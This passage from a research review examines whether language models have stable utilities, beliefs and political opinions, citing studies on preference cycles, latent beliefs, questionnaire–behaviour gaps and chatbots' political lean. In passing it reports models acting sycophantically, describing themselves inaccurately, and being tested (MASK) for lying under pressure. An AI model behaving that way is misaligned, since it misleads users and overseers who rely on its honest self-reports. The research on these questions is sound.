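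4. They picked new pairs, favouring outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far, because those choices were the most informative.
5. They asked about the new pairs, fitted the numbers again and repeated the process.

The formula that links utilities to choices comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu_x-\mu_y, \quad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

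Here $d$ is the gap between the two average utilities, $s$ is the spread of that gap, and $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If the gap is 2 and the variances are the same, it should do so 98% of the time. The formula has no term for the form of the question, so the method relies on asking each question in both orders to cancel position effects.

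The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas tossing a coin for every pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them. A simple classifier could also estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal activity almost as accurately as the fitting procedure could from their choices.

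The researchers then changed the form of the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated them into six other languages, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typos, reworded the instruction, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions inside long records of programming work. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another, while random utilities did not.

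This is good evidence for a broad ordering that doesn't depend on form. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because the gap between a kayak and an asteroid contributes far more to a correlation than the gap between two similar policies. Trhlik and colleagues likewise found that the broad order held when the writing task changed, but the exchange rates between outcomes did not.

A model also does not necessarily act on its fitted utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models performed no better when an outcome they ranked highly depended on their performance than when a low-ranked outcome did.

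### Whether the scale extends to new outcomes

Any set of choices without cycles fits some ranking, so fitting one proves little by itself. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, changing only the property that made the outcome worth choosing. They discarded sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100 "ladders".

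Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model judges outcomes on one scale, an improved version should never lose to the same outcome more often than the version below it does. Across three sizes of GPT-5.4, between 25% and 54% of the seven-step sequences passed this test with reasoning off, and between 58% and 74% passed with reasoning on.

A ladder has six steps, and a single dip at any of them counts as a failure, so these figures are less damaging than they look. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 74% would mean a dip at about one step in 20, and a pass rate of 25% would mean a dip at about one in five. However, a version that loses every comparison at every step also passes, so the pass rate includes some uninformative sequences.

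These results are compatible with a rough scale. If each version's wording adds its own small bias, neighbouring versions will sometimes swap places. But Ajayi and colleagues do rule out, at least for these models, a scale exact enough to register every improvement.

### More than one ordering

Random noise around a single utility scale can make a model's choices inconsistent, but only in certain ways. If a model chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, then under Thurstone's formula A has a higher utility than B, and B than C. The model must then choose A over C more than half the time.

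Several scales together can break this rule. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the time, it then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A when given each pair. The combined preferences are circular even though each ranking is consistent. The same thing can happen when a group of people votes.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this idea on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 jokes by funniness, 50 pedestrians by whom a runaway car should hit, 50 American cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

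The models' choices were more circular than one ranking with independent noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. The extra circularity remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so mixing wordings and orders did not cause it.

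They then fitted a model with up to five rankings:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often ranking $k$ decides the answer, $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that a coin toss decides the answer instead. To test the fit, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the held-back choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains on the pedestrians and the isotopes.

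The table gives each model's effective number of rankings, which is 2 if the model uses two rankings equally and close to 1 if it mostly uses one. An asterisk marks an estimate that did not converge properly.

| Model | Pedestrians | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
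| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first glance, this favours the persona reading, because the formula is a mixture much like the one for personas. Chawla and colleagues also describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts" that inherits the incompatible values of the many people who wrote its training data.

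The results on factual questions make that interpretation less convincing. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. It is hard to see what character would believe Denver is nearly as large as New York. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and something similar may explain some of the pedestrian rankings.

Chawla and colleagues say they cannot distinguish several rankings from one ranking whose errors are correlated across items. Estimates near five rankings mean that the fit used every ranking available to it, and in simulations the method became unreliable at five. Gemma 4 31B's choices about pedestrians were too circular for one ranking with independent noise, yet the method found only one ranking, so multiple rankings do not explain the circularity in at least that case.

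The formula also selects a ranking separately for each comparison, whereas a persona should last through a conversation and carry over to other subjects. Until someone tests whether the rankings persist in this way, the finding is evidence against a single scale for close comparisons in these fairly small models, but only weak evidence for personas.

### One belief behind sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder, also writing in September 2026, tested the latent-variable account on beliefs about facts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it read the materials of a survey experiment and judged which of two groups had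 the higher average result.

For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also asked for decisions, but told the model how sure to be before acting.

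These instructions came in three framings. One stated a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. One offered a bet that wins $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. One said that missing a real case is $r$ times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three amount to the same rule. A bet is worth taking at probability $p$ if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

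$$p\,r > 1-p, \quad \text{so } p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With $r = 4$ the threshold is 20%. The researchers used four values of $r$, which gave thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

Their statistical model gives each case one number $z$ between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief that the event is true. Each decision follows the equation at the start of this section, with the log-odds of $z$ as the position and a separate bias and slope for each question. The slopes must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They assume the numerical probability varies around $z$, which fixes the scale.

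The researchers estimated the biases and slopes on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the method ranks two cases correctly on a question that wasn't used to infer $z$. A concordance of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

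For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weak models such as Gemma 3 4B did much worse, though their decisions still tended to follow the inferred belief loosely.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the equation to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three domains. Predictions stayed accurate for the best models, accounting for about 60% to 80% of the variation, but became much less accurate for weaker ones. The result for the best models is the closest match to what the latent-variable account predicts, because the equation was fitted without examples from the framing or domain being predicted.

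Making the statistical model more flexible, with either a second hidden number for each case or a more complicated curve from belief to answer, did not improve its predictions. In the best language models, the answer to the question asking for a numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For these models and subjects, asking for a probability is therefore a good way to measure the belief.

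The study did not test the most disruptive change of form, which is reordering the options. In the published prompts, the option to act always comes first, so a preference for the first option would be counted as part of each decision's bias and go unnoticed. The researchers also kept only cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 questions, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

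### How framing effects can leave a belief intact

Weaker models in the study often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action. The fitted equation shows how such a model could still have a settled belief, even though it treats the same risk differently depending on the description.

A decision is equally likely to go either way when $a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z} = 0$. The value of $z$ that solves this equation is the threshold the model actually uses, which may differ from the one in the prompt. Suppose a model follows an instruction to screen patients at a threshold of 33.3% but accepts the equivalent bet only at 50%, and both slopes $b_j$ are 5. If it estimates a patient's probability of disease at 40%, it will recommend screening 81% of the time and accept the bet 12% of the time.

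Those two answers contradict each other if the model is supposed to follow the instructions exactly. But both depend on the same 40% belief. If the patient were older and the model's belief rose to 60%, both answers would shift towards acting, to 99.6% and 88%. The framing changes how the model turns a belief into a decision, but not the belief itself. As Smolin and Wilder note, caution about bets could even be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk.

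The same could be true of opinions. A model might need a stronger leaning to write "yes, I approve" than to pick the approving end of a scale. But the framing effects in Smolin and Wilder's data had largely disappeared in the strongest models, so this explanation was needed mainly for weaker ones.

### From beliefs about facts to opinions

The method would transfer easily, though the results might not be as good. A researcher could replace the patients with a few hundred policies, ask a model about each in 16 forms, infer its position on each from some of the answers and use that to predict the rest.

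Each of Smolin and Wilder's prompts contained the evidence for its answer. A model could make a new estimate each time from the patient's age and blood pressure history, and its 16 answers would agree because the evidence was the same. A question about capital punishment usually contains no such evidence, so any consistency in the answers has to come from the model's training.

Factual questions also have a correct answer, and estimates agree more as they get closer to it. More capable models are better at judging who has kidney disease, and this alone would make their answers to different questions agree more. Whether taxes are too high has no correct answer, or at least none that everyone accepts, so greater accuracy can't explain why a model's answers on it agree.

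Finally, the three framings in the study are arithmetically equivalent, but there is no formula for what rating of a policy on a seven-point scale should correspond to choosing it over another policy. A researcher would have to estimate that relation from the data, and could mistake a change in what the question asks about for a change in its format.

Some evidence on values suggests that part of the result carries over. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave open models 5,144 everyday, moral and AI-related dilemmas. The models rated each possible response on its own and later chose between two responses, shown in both orders. Of the 35 model set-ups tested, 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In all 17, the ratings predicted the choices better than chance in each of four collections of dilemmas, and ten of the set-ups passed every statistical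 check. The median score was 73%, where 50% is chance.

That is clearly better than nothing but weaker than the results for beliefs. The ranking of ten basic values inferred from a model's ratings also had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking inferred from its choices. The correlation fell to 0.43 when Chetvergov and colleagues compared the ratings with values that software detected in the model's own written answers, though detection errors may explain some of the drop.

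The comparison isn't entirely fair to values, because the models tested on values were mostly small or medium-sized open models, while the strongest results for beliefs came from much more capable ones. The evidence still supports a shared leaning behind a model's ratings and choices, but that leaning isn't yet clear enough to identify from a single answer.

### When averaging recovers the position

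If a model has a real position and each form of a question adds its own error, averaging the answers across many forms can estimate that position. This works only if the errors are largely independent of one another and centred on zero, so that they cancel.

Suppose a model's true position on a policy is +0.2 on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Four forms of the question push its answers in different directions.

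| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 | Form 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the form | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Answer if all forms share an extra push of −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Without the shared push, the average is exactly right even though one of the four answers is on the wrong side, but the push moves the average to the wrong side. The answers are equally spread out in both cases, so the researcher can't detect the shared push by checking how much the forms disagree. Adding more forms with the same push would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

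Partly shared errors are nearly as bad. If the errors of any two forms correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ forms reduce the error only as much as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forms would. At a correlation of 0.3, fifty forms are worth about 3.2 independent ones, and no number of forms is worth more than 3.3. Fifty paraphrases of one multiple-choice question probably share a good deal of error, since the options and the reply format are the same in all of them.

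A researcher who knows that question forms share a bias can add forms biased in the opposite direction, as counterbalancing does for position. Forced choice has no opposite form, and in Khan and colleagues' test only a neutral option removed the difference in scores.

Some influences that shift a model's answers the same way in every format may not be errors. Suppose post-training has made a model sound balanced on every political question, in every format. Researchers can then measure only the combined effect of the model's position and this habit. They could call the habit a bias that hides a left-wing position, or they could say that the model's position is now close to neutral. If the habit also appears in ordinary conversations, the second description better fits the definition of a stable opinion, because that definition concerns what the model is disposed to do.

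### What averaging can hide

Averaging percentages can make a leaning look weaker than it is, even when biases cancel exactly. Suppose a model would favour a policy 73% of the time, or with log-odds of 1, if the order of the options had no effect. If listing the policy first adds 3 to the log-odds and listing it second subtracts 3, the model favours the policy 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 55%.

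With greedy decoding the average would be exactly 50%, hiding the leaning. So a model that always picks the first option may still have a leaning that the format overrides. Averaging the log-odds instead, (4 − 2)/2, gives the correct value of 1. But this requires the model's probabilities or many sampled answers, and if the model gives the same letter every time, the samples contain too little information to calculate the log-odds.

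In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) studied what models would like to become by having four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities included honesty and pride, and every pair appeared in both orders under eight descriptions of the update. Changing the description significantly changed how often a quality won in only 26 of 384 comparisons.

Yet for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, the answer flipped in nearly half of the pairs with a clear answer when the options swapped places. Yazan scored each flip as a tie, which kept position from creating false winners. The stable ranking therefore comes from the pairs that didn't flip, and a quality that scored 50% may have won and lost equally often or mostly tied. The test may also have missed small changes, since all the significant changes that Yazan describes are at least 11 percentage points.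 And 16 of the 26 significant changes arose when the update was for another AI assistant, which is arguably a different question.

### Choosing which forms to average

An average over forms also depends on which forms the researcher includes. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They used these versions to compare baby names, fictional cities and plain numbers, presenting every pair in both orders.

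Some preferences remained after the averaging. All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing them between 70% and 79% of the time, and most preferred names that begin with a vowel. But in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers studied most closely, all 21 plotted preferences varied between wordings more than chance would explain. Some wordings strengthened a preference, and others weakened or reversed it.

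One of the 50 questions asked which name the model would "put first", and the model overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. A person might well read the question the same way. If half the questions had been worded like it, the average would have shown a strong preference for names near the start of the alphabet. Leaving that question out would be reasonable, but Blumer and colleagues found no obvious explanation for most of the other differences between wordings, so there is no equally good reason to remove those wordings.

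A model is probably close to undecided on trivial subjects like names and numbers, so wording should matter more there than it does for firm political views. But political surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models on the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and found that language was one of the largest influences on their scores, especially on the economic axis. A model's average score over English prompts may therefore differ from its average over all 14 languages, and neither is the correct average for every purpose.

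Some question forms may also measure different preferences, as Hung's instruments perhaps did. A researcher could choose among forms by starting from a practical question, such as what a chatbot tells voters about rent control. The researcher could then collect the questions voters ask and weight each form by how often they use it. The result would describe the chatbot's typical answer to the public, although a voter who used a rare form could still get the opposite answer.

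## Whether survey answers match what models write and do elsewhere

An average over every sensible form of a survey question describes only how a model answers survey questions. Suppose post-training has taught a model to tick "strongly agree" on any statement in favour of environmental protection, whatever the wording or option order. Its score will be perfectly reliable, yet it might write equally convincing essays for and against a carbon tax, and advise a town council either way. A stable opinion should also show in the essays and the advice, because these are ordinary tasks for a chatbot, unlike filling in a questionnaire.

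In psychology, a test's validity is the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing, such as a questionnaire and ratings of essays. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later behaviour, such as which policy a model recommends.

Reliability limits both, because noise can't predict anything. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed

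$$r_{xy} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.95 and a behavioural measure with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.62. The correlation can also be zero, however reliable both measures are.

### A reliable questionnaire that barely predicts behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a questionnaire written specifically for models, which gives nearly the same scores every time. Its items cover habits such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. To check whether the answers were true, the study also gave the 25 models 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of the replies for the five traits the questionnaire measures.

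Models' descriptions of themselves correlated with people's ratings of them at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low figure. People agreed most about how guarded a model was, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with how guarded the models said they were. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was higher, at 0.40, for the tendency to add unrequested material, although models' answers about this tendency hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

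With 25 models, the estimate for any one trait is imprecise, but the 95% confidence interval for the average across traits runs only from −0.07 to 0.18. The study also had other language models rate the replies. On one trait, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checks a questionnaire only against another language model's ratings may therefore judge it valid when people's ratings would not support that conclusion.

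### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the replies the models are likely to write. Eight open models filled in two questionnaires on ten basic values and two on personality. The comparison used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made replies. Earlier research had linked many of these replies to a value or trait by finding out what sort of people identified with them.

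The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. To score a model on a given value, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies linked to that value within each request, then averaged those results across all requests that had at least one such reply.

The two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their rankings correlated at only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from the replies. For personality, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. People's questionnaire scores, however, helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure something in common in people.

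The reply scores may be mostly noise, so the results don't show that models' writing lacks consistent values. The probability of a whole reply depends heavily on its length and phrasing, and Song and colleagues found that replies linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than random groups of replies. They take this as a sign that the consistency on questionnaires doesn't come from a real disposition. But scores with so little internal consistency would correlate weakly even with a perfect measure of a model's values. Adjusting for length did not eliminate the gap, but length is only one source of noise.

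A second experiment gives better evidence about the questionnaires themselves. Models could usually identify the value or trait behind a questionnaire item, but almost never the one behind a ready-made reply. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the intended trait explained less of the variation in answers. Its share fell from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire, and from 53% to 43% on the values questionnaire, where the evidence was weaker. Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning, since outlasting everyone else in a conversation is more extreme than being talkative. The rest suggests that models were consistent partly because they recognised what each item was about, and most political survey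 items are just as easy to recognise.

Personas also affected the two measures differently. When the researchers told models to answer as a right-wing or left-wing person, the questionnaire scores moved roughly in line with how such people differ in European surveys. The reply probabilities moved in the expected direction for the left-wing persona but in the opposite direction to the one expected for the right-wing persona. Both personas may therefore have pushed the probabilities in much the same direction, perhaps because any added instruction changes how a model writes.

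### When the questionnaire is the unstable part

Low agreement between a questionnaire and behaviour doesn't show which of the two is unstable. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured the stability of both. They gave ten models a 40-item questionnaire on the same ten values and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one request, a parent objects to an ex-partner's plan to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted and proposing a meeting about their agreement. Each of the four options in a question expresses a different value, so a model's choices show which values it favours in practice.

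The researchers had five language models each reword the prompts and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the five versions divided by the mean. It averaged 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the choices. For a questionnaire score of 4 out of 6, 9.3% is about 0.37 points. For a value that a model chooses 10% of the time, 2.5% is a quarter of a percentage point. Someone using only the questionnaire might conclude that the models' values were unsettled, although their pattern of choices hardly changed.

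However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. One version of the questionnaire asked models about their "reasoning patterns" and another about their "personal feelings or subjective experiences", and a model could reasonably answer the two differently. The figure for choices also averages over thousands of questions, so many individual choices could have changed without affecting it. Each model's scores on a Chinese translation of the questionnaire correlated at 0.95 or more with its scores in English, so the questionnaire was stable in at least this respect.

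The correlation between the values models reported and the values they chose was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took a shorter version of the test. Because only ten values were correlated, these figures are too imprecise to show that people are more consistent than models.

The stable choices may also be weak evidence about values. Every pair of models had patterns of choice that correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the average person's pattern correlated with theirs at 0.99. Some options were probably just better advice than others. Proposing a calm meeting, for example, is sensible whatever the parent values most. A model that reliably picks good advice would make stable choices even if it had no firm priorities among the ten values.

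### Specific questions predict better than broad ones

Broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict what they do better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether intentions are also the better predictor in 11 models. Before a card game about risk, for instance, they asked each model how much it agreed with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". Other tasks measured sycophancy (a tendency to go along with the user) and honesty about how confident a model was.

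The specific questions predicted behaviour on these three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40 when they were asked in the same conversation as the task. Personality scores barely predicted it. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers, as Kocielnik and colleagues had expected from research on people.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations.

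| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Over all four tasks, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation across conversations. On sycophancy, models described themselves fairly similarly in both settings, but their behaviour in one setting did not predict their behaviour in the other, apparently because they acted differently after reading their own answers.

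These correlations come from running each model under different temperatures, random seeds and instructions, so they depend on the model's answers varying between runs. The answers of a model with a completely fixed disposition would vary little, so its correlation could be near zero even if its behavior always matched its survey answers.

A political survey item names a specific subject, so it is more like a stated intention than a personality trait. The failure of personality questionnaires to predict models' behavior is therefore weaker evidence against political surveys than it might seem. But specific wording doesn't guarantee that answers will match behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios directly from a questionnaire's statements and found that 25 models' agreement with the statements still poorly predicted their choices in the scenarios.

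### Stable answers about the wrong thing

Different questionnaires can also agree because they all pick up the same answering style. Plisiecki and colleagues found that one dimension accounted for nearly half of the differences between 50 models, while the next largest accounted for only 12.0%. The first dimension probably reflects such a style. Models at one end of it more readily claimed inner experiences and gave less socially desirable answers than models at the other.

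To test this interpretation, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical person. If models differ mainly in whether they claim experiences for themselves, they should disagree less when describing somebody else's. The items on which disagreement shrank most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and appearance. A score that gave more weight to items with a larger drop in disagreement correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension.

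A model that denies having feelings could therefore get the same low empathy score on every retest and rewording, but the score would describe how it talks about itself, not how it treats an upset user. Closely related models can differ greatly in this respect. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of the 50 models. The highest score was 8.1.

The same problem can arise with politics. If a developer trains a model to choose "neither agree nor disagree" on every political item, the model will look like a firm centrist on any questionnaire, even if its essays usually favour one side.

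### Political views in multiple choice and free text

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice answers with short written ones on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Three language models scored the written answers on the same five-point scale as the multiple-choice ones. Across seven open-weight models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases.

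This agreement is much better than in the personality studies, but not all of it reflects the models' own views. The researchers used loaded wording in every question they asked in both formats. One version asked whether Britain should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other asked whether Britain should give it "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". If a model follows the slant of the question in both formats, its scores will agree even if it has no view of its own.

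Most models followed the slant of the wording to some extent. Changing only the loaded terms reversed the side that the open-weight models took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of written ones. Written answers may therefore be a steadier guide to a model's position, but the evidence is limited because the reversal rate for written answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never changed sides in multiple choice, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 20.9% of pairs.

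Written answers were less steady when the question assumed a disputed claim, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" But a model can explain the argument for such a claim without agreeing with it, so these answers are weak evidence that its opinion changed.

### The lean in open-ended answers

Many tests of open-ended answers have found that models lean left. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning or only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3, and 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing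 platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and presented both sides 93% of the time.

Models also lean left when users ask for a piece of writing instead of an opinion. *IssueBench* (2025) measured which side models took in realistic writing tasks, and found every model closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on at least 17 of 20 issues. GPT-3.5 also scored on the left of the Political Compass Test, so a general lean to the left is not just a product of the multiple-choice format.

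The results for particular models are less consistent. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The Post's test also found a left lean in Gemini, whose few one-sided answers all leaned that way, but Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. The choice of questions may explain the difference. On trans rights, for example, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position in the Post's test too.

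### What a shared lean shows about one model

When many models share a political lean, it probably has a common cause. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may also have learned from other chatbots' outputs. Six left-leaning models are therefore not six independent pieces of evidence. The test itself may also produce some of the agreement. The Decoder points out that on some topics the answer that counts as right-leaning conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a model could give the "left" answer simply because it is accurate.

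Opinions with a shared cause can still be real, since people also get many of their political views from the same parents, schools and newspapers. But a general lean, like GPT-3.5's overall score on the Political Compass Test, is weak evidence of a view on a single issue. Given DeepSeek V4 Pro's 70%, the model is more likely to favour rent control in a new essay, but it may not do so in most essays on the subject.

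A model's political lean can also depend on who is asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave eight models the same survey questions after a short description of the user. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the average answer 0.61 to 1.48 points towards the liberal side of the five-point scale. A test that doesn't describe the user measures only one point in the range of answers a model gives to different users.

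A researcher can learn about a model's opinion on an issue by asking it for several kinds of writing about proposals that point in opposite political directions. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this before the Swedish election of September 2026, in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 proposals and scored the texts from −2 for complete opposition to +2 for complete support. They warn against reading support for a proposal as ideology, because the proposals point in different political directions. No model wrote mostly against any proposal unless the prompt asked it to. The prompts probably encouraged support, since a typical "neutral" one asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

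Two of the proposals were to introduce a third legal gender and to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Grok 4.3 scored −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second, so it leaned towards the conservative side of both. A habit of supporting whatever the prompt proposes can't explain that, although only 37 of Grok's 77 texts on a third gender opposed the change. Another 25 were balanced, 12 supported it and three were refusals. The other five models argued for both proposals on average, scoring +0.83 on introducing a third gender and +0.79 on repealing the Act. Their essays on this subject are therefore better evidence of a habit of supporting the proposal in the prompt than of an opinion about legal gender.

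## How scale, reasoning and post-training change the sensitivity

The models compared so far differ in size, in whether they reason before answering and in how their developers trained them. Each account of where answers come from predicts how these differences should affect sensitivity to form. If form effects are measurement error around a real position, they should shrink as models become more capable. If answers come from a mixture of personas, post-training should narrow the mixture, but a meaningful change of context should still change the answers. If models have no opinions, their answers should be steady only where they were trained to give a particular answer.

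### Larger models vary less

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters 71 personality questions. They asked the questions one after another in a single conversation and repeated this in 250 random orders. The larger the model, the less its answer to a given question depended on the order.

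Tosato and colleagues emphasise that even the largest models had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, and suggest that current models may be unable to behave consistently. But a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is mild variation for an average question, though answers to some questions may vary much more.

Part of the improvement with size may also come from the limits of the five-point rating scale. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, which put their answers closer to the ends of the scale and leaves less room for variation. The standard deviation can be as high as 2 when answers average 3, but no higher than 0.87 when they average 4.8.

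*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that consistency also rises with size for factual beliefs. The benchmark tests whether models lie under pressure, so the researchers first had to establish what each model believed. They asked about each fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. They recorded that a model had no belief if its answers conflicted, which happened less often with larger models.

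They left out disputed questions, so the result isn't directly about opinions. Larger models also knew more of the facts, which alone makes factual answers more consistent. The same may have happened in Smolin and Wilder's study.

Certainty probably explains much of the link between capability and steadiness. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how certain models were by having them judge each option separately, so that order couldn't matter. The models then chose from the full list in two different orders. The less certain they were, the more often the order changed their choice, usually from one highly ranked option to another. These were decision tasks rather than opinion questions, but Huang's formula for moral dilemmas predicts the same pattern.

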